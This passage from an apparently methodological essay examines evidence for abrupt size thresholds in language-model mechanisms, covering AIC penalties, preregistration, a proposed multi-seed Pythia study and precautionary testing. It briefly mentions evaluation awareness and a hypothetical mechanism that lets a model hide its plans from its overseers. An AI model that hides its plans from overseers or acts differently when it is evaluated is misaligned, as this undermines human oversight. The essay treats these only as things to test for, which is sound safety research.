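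The other way is AIC, the criterion that Bi and colleagues used for grokking. It normally adds a penalty of 2 for each constant, which gives 6 for the step and 8 for the curve. If both fit equally well, AIC favours the step by 2 points. But *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) shows that the penalty for the location of a jump should be 6 instead of 2, because the best-fitting location can fit chance variation in the data much more than an ordinary constant can. (For a bend in a line without a gap, the penalty remains 2.) The step's total penalty is then 10, and AIC favours the curve by 2 points on the same data. This result is for large samples, so 6 is only a rough guide for a handful of models. Still, an analysis with the usual penalty is biased towards finding jumps.

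Five model sizes with one result each can seldom settle the matter. A curve with four constants can pass almost exactly through five points. Its summed squared error then approaches zero, and its AIC can become extremely low whether or not the curve is right. The usual correction for small samples is to add

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of results and k is the number of constants, including one for the size of the noise. With five results, the denominator is 0 for the step and −1 for the curve, so the correction can't be used. Leaving out one size doesn't help, because that leaves four points to determine four constants.

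More data can't rule out a very steep logistic curve in favor of a true step, because the curve approaches a step as it gets steeper. Forecasters can manage without this distinction if they estimate the transition width, with an interval, and check whether the whole interval lies below the increase in model size they want to forecast across. Fixing the curve's floor and ceiling in advance makes this much easier, since only the location and width are left to estimate.

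### Recording the prediction first

Researchers who choose the score after seeing the results can often find one that jumps at some model size. Preregistration makes this harder. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) define it as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before carrying out the study. They note that it is increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed by NLP researchers.

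Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapt pre-registration to machine learning. In their example, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. Without pre-registration, a researcher who tried both could publish only the first result. Their template asks researchers to record the question, data, score and baselines before training, and to make a second record before testing.

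For a claim about model size, the second record would contain the forecast for the held-out model. It should give a number or a probability and state which result would count as a failure. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people disagree on whether reviewers should assess the plan beforehand. A public time stamp is enough to prove that a forecast preceded the result, but a reviewer could also object that the forecast is too vague to be proved wrong.

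Howe shows that it is practical to make predictions about mechanisms in advance. The forecasts for induction heads were time-stamped before the data existed, and the paper also reports the predictions that failed. One failed prediction was that previous-token heads would form even when the training text had no repetition. Howe also developed rules on Pythia and finalized them before applying them to two generations of OLMo models. In both, the previous-token heads formed before the ability to copy repeated text, as predicted.

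### A study that a small team could afford

Dong's possible size threshold for inferring labels from examples in the prompt lies between the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. So far, the only evidence for it is a difference between those two models. The following study would test whether the change is abrupt. It is designed for a forecaster who wants to predict the effect of doubling model size, so "abrupt" here means that the change takes less than one doubling, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

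Van der Wal and colleagues have released ten runs at both sizes, and researchers would add three sizes in between. Token embedding tables make up most of the parameters in models this small, so researchers would space the sizes by the number of parameters outside those tables.

| Total parameters | Outside the token tables | Layers | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 10, released |
| 86M | 28M | 7 | 10, new |
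| 104M | 39M | 8 | 10, new |
| 130M | 60M | 10 | 10, new |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 10, released |

Neighbouring model sizes are 0.15 to 0.18 orders of magnitude apart, about half the width in question. Every run trains on 300 billion tokens of the Pythia text with the same batch size. The models in the 30 new runs have 3.2 billion parameters in total, so training them all takes about as much compute as training one model of that size on the same number of tokens.

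Each prompt gives several words with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for animals and "bar" for plants, and ends with a new word. A partner prompt is identical except that the two labels are swapped. Researchers copy the outputs of selected attention heads from the partner prompt into the original and measure how far the difference between the two labels' logits moves towards the partner's right answer. The last example's label is the right answer for the new word in only half of the prompts, so a model that just repeats the latest label scores zero on average.

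Different heads may implement the mechanism in different runs, so researchers select them separately in each run, using half of the prompts, and measure the effect on the other half. A run counts as having the mechanism if the average shift is at least 1 and exceeds the shift from at least 95 of 100 random sets of the same number of heads. The cut-off is the same for every run. Howe at first defined success as half of each run's own maximum, but one outlier late in training made that definition unreliable. Researchers would also report the average shift without any cut-off, and the number of successful runs with cut-offs of 0.5 and 2.

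**Controls.** The same procedure has to detect the copying of repeated text at every size, and it should find nothing in networks with random weights. Researchers also need to measure several checkpoints from each run, because small models can lose a mechanism during training, and someone who tested only the finished model could conclude that it never formed. Howe found that the strongest induction score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

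To decide whether the change is abrupt, researchers fit a logistic curve from 0 to 1 to the share of successful runs. The 95% interval for the curve's width includes every width whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The change is abrupt if the whole interval is below 0.3, and not abrupt if the whole interval is above 0.3. Otherwise the study is undecided, and they train ten more runs at each new size, as preregistered. The table shows three possible results, calculated as if the sizes were evenly spaced.

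| Successful runs out of 10, from smallest to largest model | Estimated width | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | close to 0 | 0 to 0.2 | abrupt |
| 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.1 | not abrupt |

Five sizes are enough here because the curve has only two free constants, there are 50 runs to fit, and the new sizes lie inside the range where the change happens. With one run per size, the first result would look just as clear, with the mechanism absent at the three smallest sizes and present at the two largest, but the interval would reach about 1.1 orders of magnitude.

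It could also count against abruptness if the average shift rises steadily across the sizes where the yes-or-no count stays at zero, or if the jump moves to another size when the cut-off changes. If the positive control fails in the smallest models, the study can't show whether the mechanism is absent from them.

Even the first result in the table wouldn't show that parameter count is the cause, because the number of layers doubles from 6 to 12 over the same range. One useful follow-up experiment would be to train 6-layer models wide enough to have as many parameters outside the token tables as the 160-million-parameter model. If they lack the mechanism, depth is the more likely cause. Another would be to train the 70-million-parameter models for twice as long. If they gain the mechanism, the supposed size threshold depends partly on training length.

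### Four published claims, graded

The next table applies the standard to four claims discussed earlier. "Not tested" means that no study described here provides the evidence.

| Claim | Present or absent | Threshold or trend in one family | Abrupt in size | Size as cause | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier features take over at 6.7 billion parameters | Present in all ten models | Weak, one run per size | Not shown | Refuted | Fails |
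| Planning features develop with size in Qwen-3 | Good from 4 billion, thin below | Moderate, one run per size | No, looks gradual | Not tested | Mixed |
| Evaluation awareness follows a power law | Readable, use not tested | Fails in two families | Not claimed | Not tested | Fails |
| Induction heads need two layers | Strong | Strong, for depth | Not a claim about parameter count | Depth, not parameter count | Good |

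None of the four claims has enough evidence to establish an abrupt change at a particular parameter count. The claim about induction heads has the strongest support because researchers know why one layer is not enough and have tested that explanation directly.

Hanna and Ameisen have the best evidence on planning because they intervened on the features in models of several sizes. The grade for other models is mixed because Ma and Rui used different tests from Maar and colleagues and got different results. Ma and Rui also reported uncertainty well. They generated 100 samples for each test in the largest Gemma model, but from only five pairs of prompts, so they calculated their interval from the variation between pairs. This gave 48% to 78% for a measured rate of 63%. Treating the samples as independent would have made the interval about a third narrower.

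*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* proposed the power law as a forecasting tool. That use requires the evidence in the last row of the standard, but a universal power law already fails in the two model families that Manek sampled most densely.

### The cost at the largest sizes

One objection is that nobody can train a very large model ten times. Ahmadian and colleagues report that one 52-billion-parameter model took about 20 days to train on 2,048 processor cores, so ten runs would have occupied the same hardware for 200 days. A 6-billion-parameter model trained for 75,000 steps took three days on 128 cores, which means the larger model used about 107 times as many core-hours. Even PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because its developers chose to use their compute for more seeds and checkpoints.

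The cost affects where researchers should spend their money, but it does not make weak evidence stronger. Repeated runs matter most near the supposed threshold and at sizes where the mechanism is supposedly absent, where models cost less to train than the largest one. Partial runs can help too, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that early checkpoints predicted the behaviour of their finished models. Refuting a claim costs much less than establishing one, because a single counterexample, such as their 52-billion-parameter model, can be enough.

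If a mechanism exists only in models with more than 100 billion parameters, studying small models won't reveal where it begins, and few organisations could train enough large ones to find out. Researchers can still report that one model has the mechanism and another lacks it, but they should not use the word "threshold" until there is evidence for one.

### Evidence for belief and evidence for precaution

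The standard for asserting a jump should stay the same even if the mechanism is dangerous, for example one that lets a model hide its plans from its overseers. A more serious objection is that waiting for ten runs per size would be reckless in such a case, which is a good reason to act early, before a jump has been established.

In medicine, the GRADE system keeps the two questions apart. It rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates a recommendation as strong or weak. More than 110 guideline organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. Panels should generally avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low, because they can't be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. But *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* lists five situations in which GRADE allows them,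 including a threat to life. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes how a group writing guidance on meningococcal disease, which can kill within hours, made a strong recommendation on one question despite very low-quality evidence.

The same reasoning works for dangerous mechanisms in AI models. Let p be the probability that the next model has the mechanism, d the chance that a test would catch it in time, H the harm this would prevent, and C the cost of the test. The test is worth running if

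p · d · H > C.

If a test costs $1 million, has a 50% chance of catching the mechanism in time, and would then prevent $1 billion of harm, a developer should run it whenever the probability p that the mechanism will appear in the next model is above 0.2%. A probability near 0.2% is still too low to justify announcing that the mechanism will appear.

Failing to find the mechanism in a single small model doesn't establish that it is absent, so that result also gives a developer little reason to skip the test on the next model. A narrow transition gives little warning, so a developer who doesn't know the transition's width should space tests closely enough to catch the narrowest one that the evidence allows.

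Measures that are more burdensome or less flexible need more evidence. A law that exempts all models below 10 billion parameters relies on smaller models lacking the mechanism, even when trained with a better recipe. It therefore needs good evidence that the mechanism is absent below that size, that size is the cause, and that the same threshold holds in other model families. A rule that every new model must be tested, whatever its size, needs none of this evidence.

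Exceptions for emergencies can also become a habit. Earlier studies of medical guidelines found that between 12% and 50% of recommendations didn't match the certainty of their evidence. Publishing the certainty of the evidence alongside the strength of the recommendation makes such mismatches easy to see. A safety team might write, "The evidence for an abrupt change has very low certainty. We strongly recommend testing the next model." Readers could then agree with the recommendation without believing that the change is abrupt.
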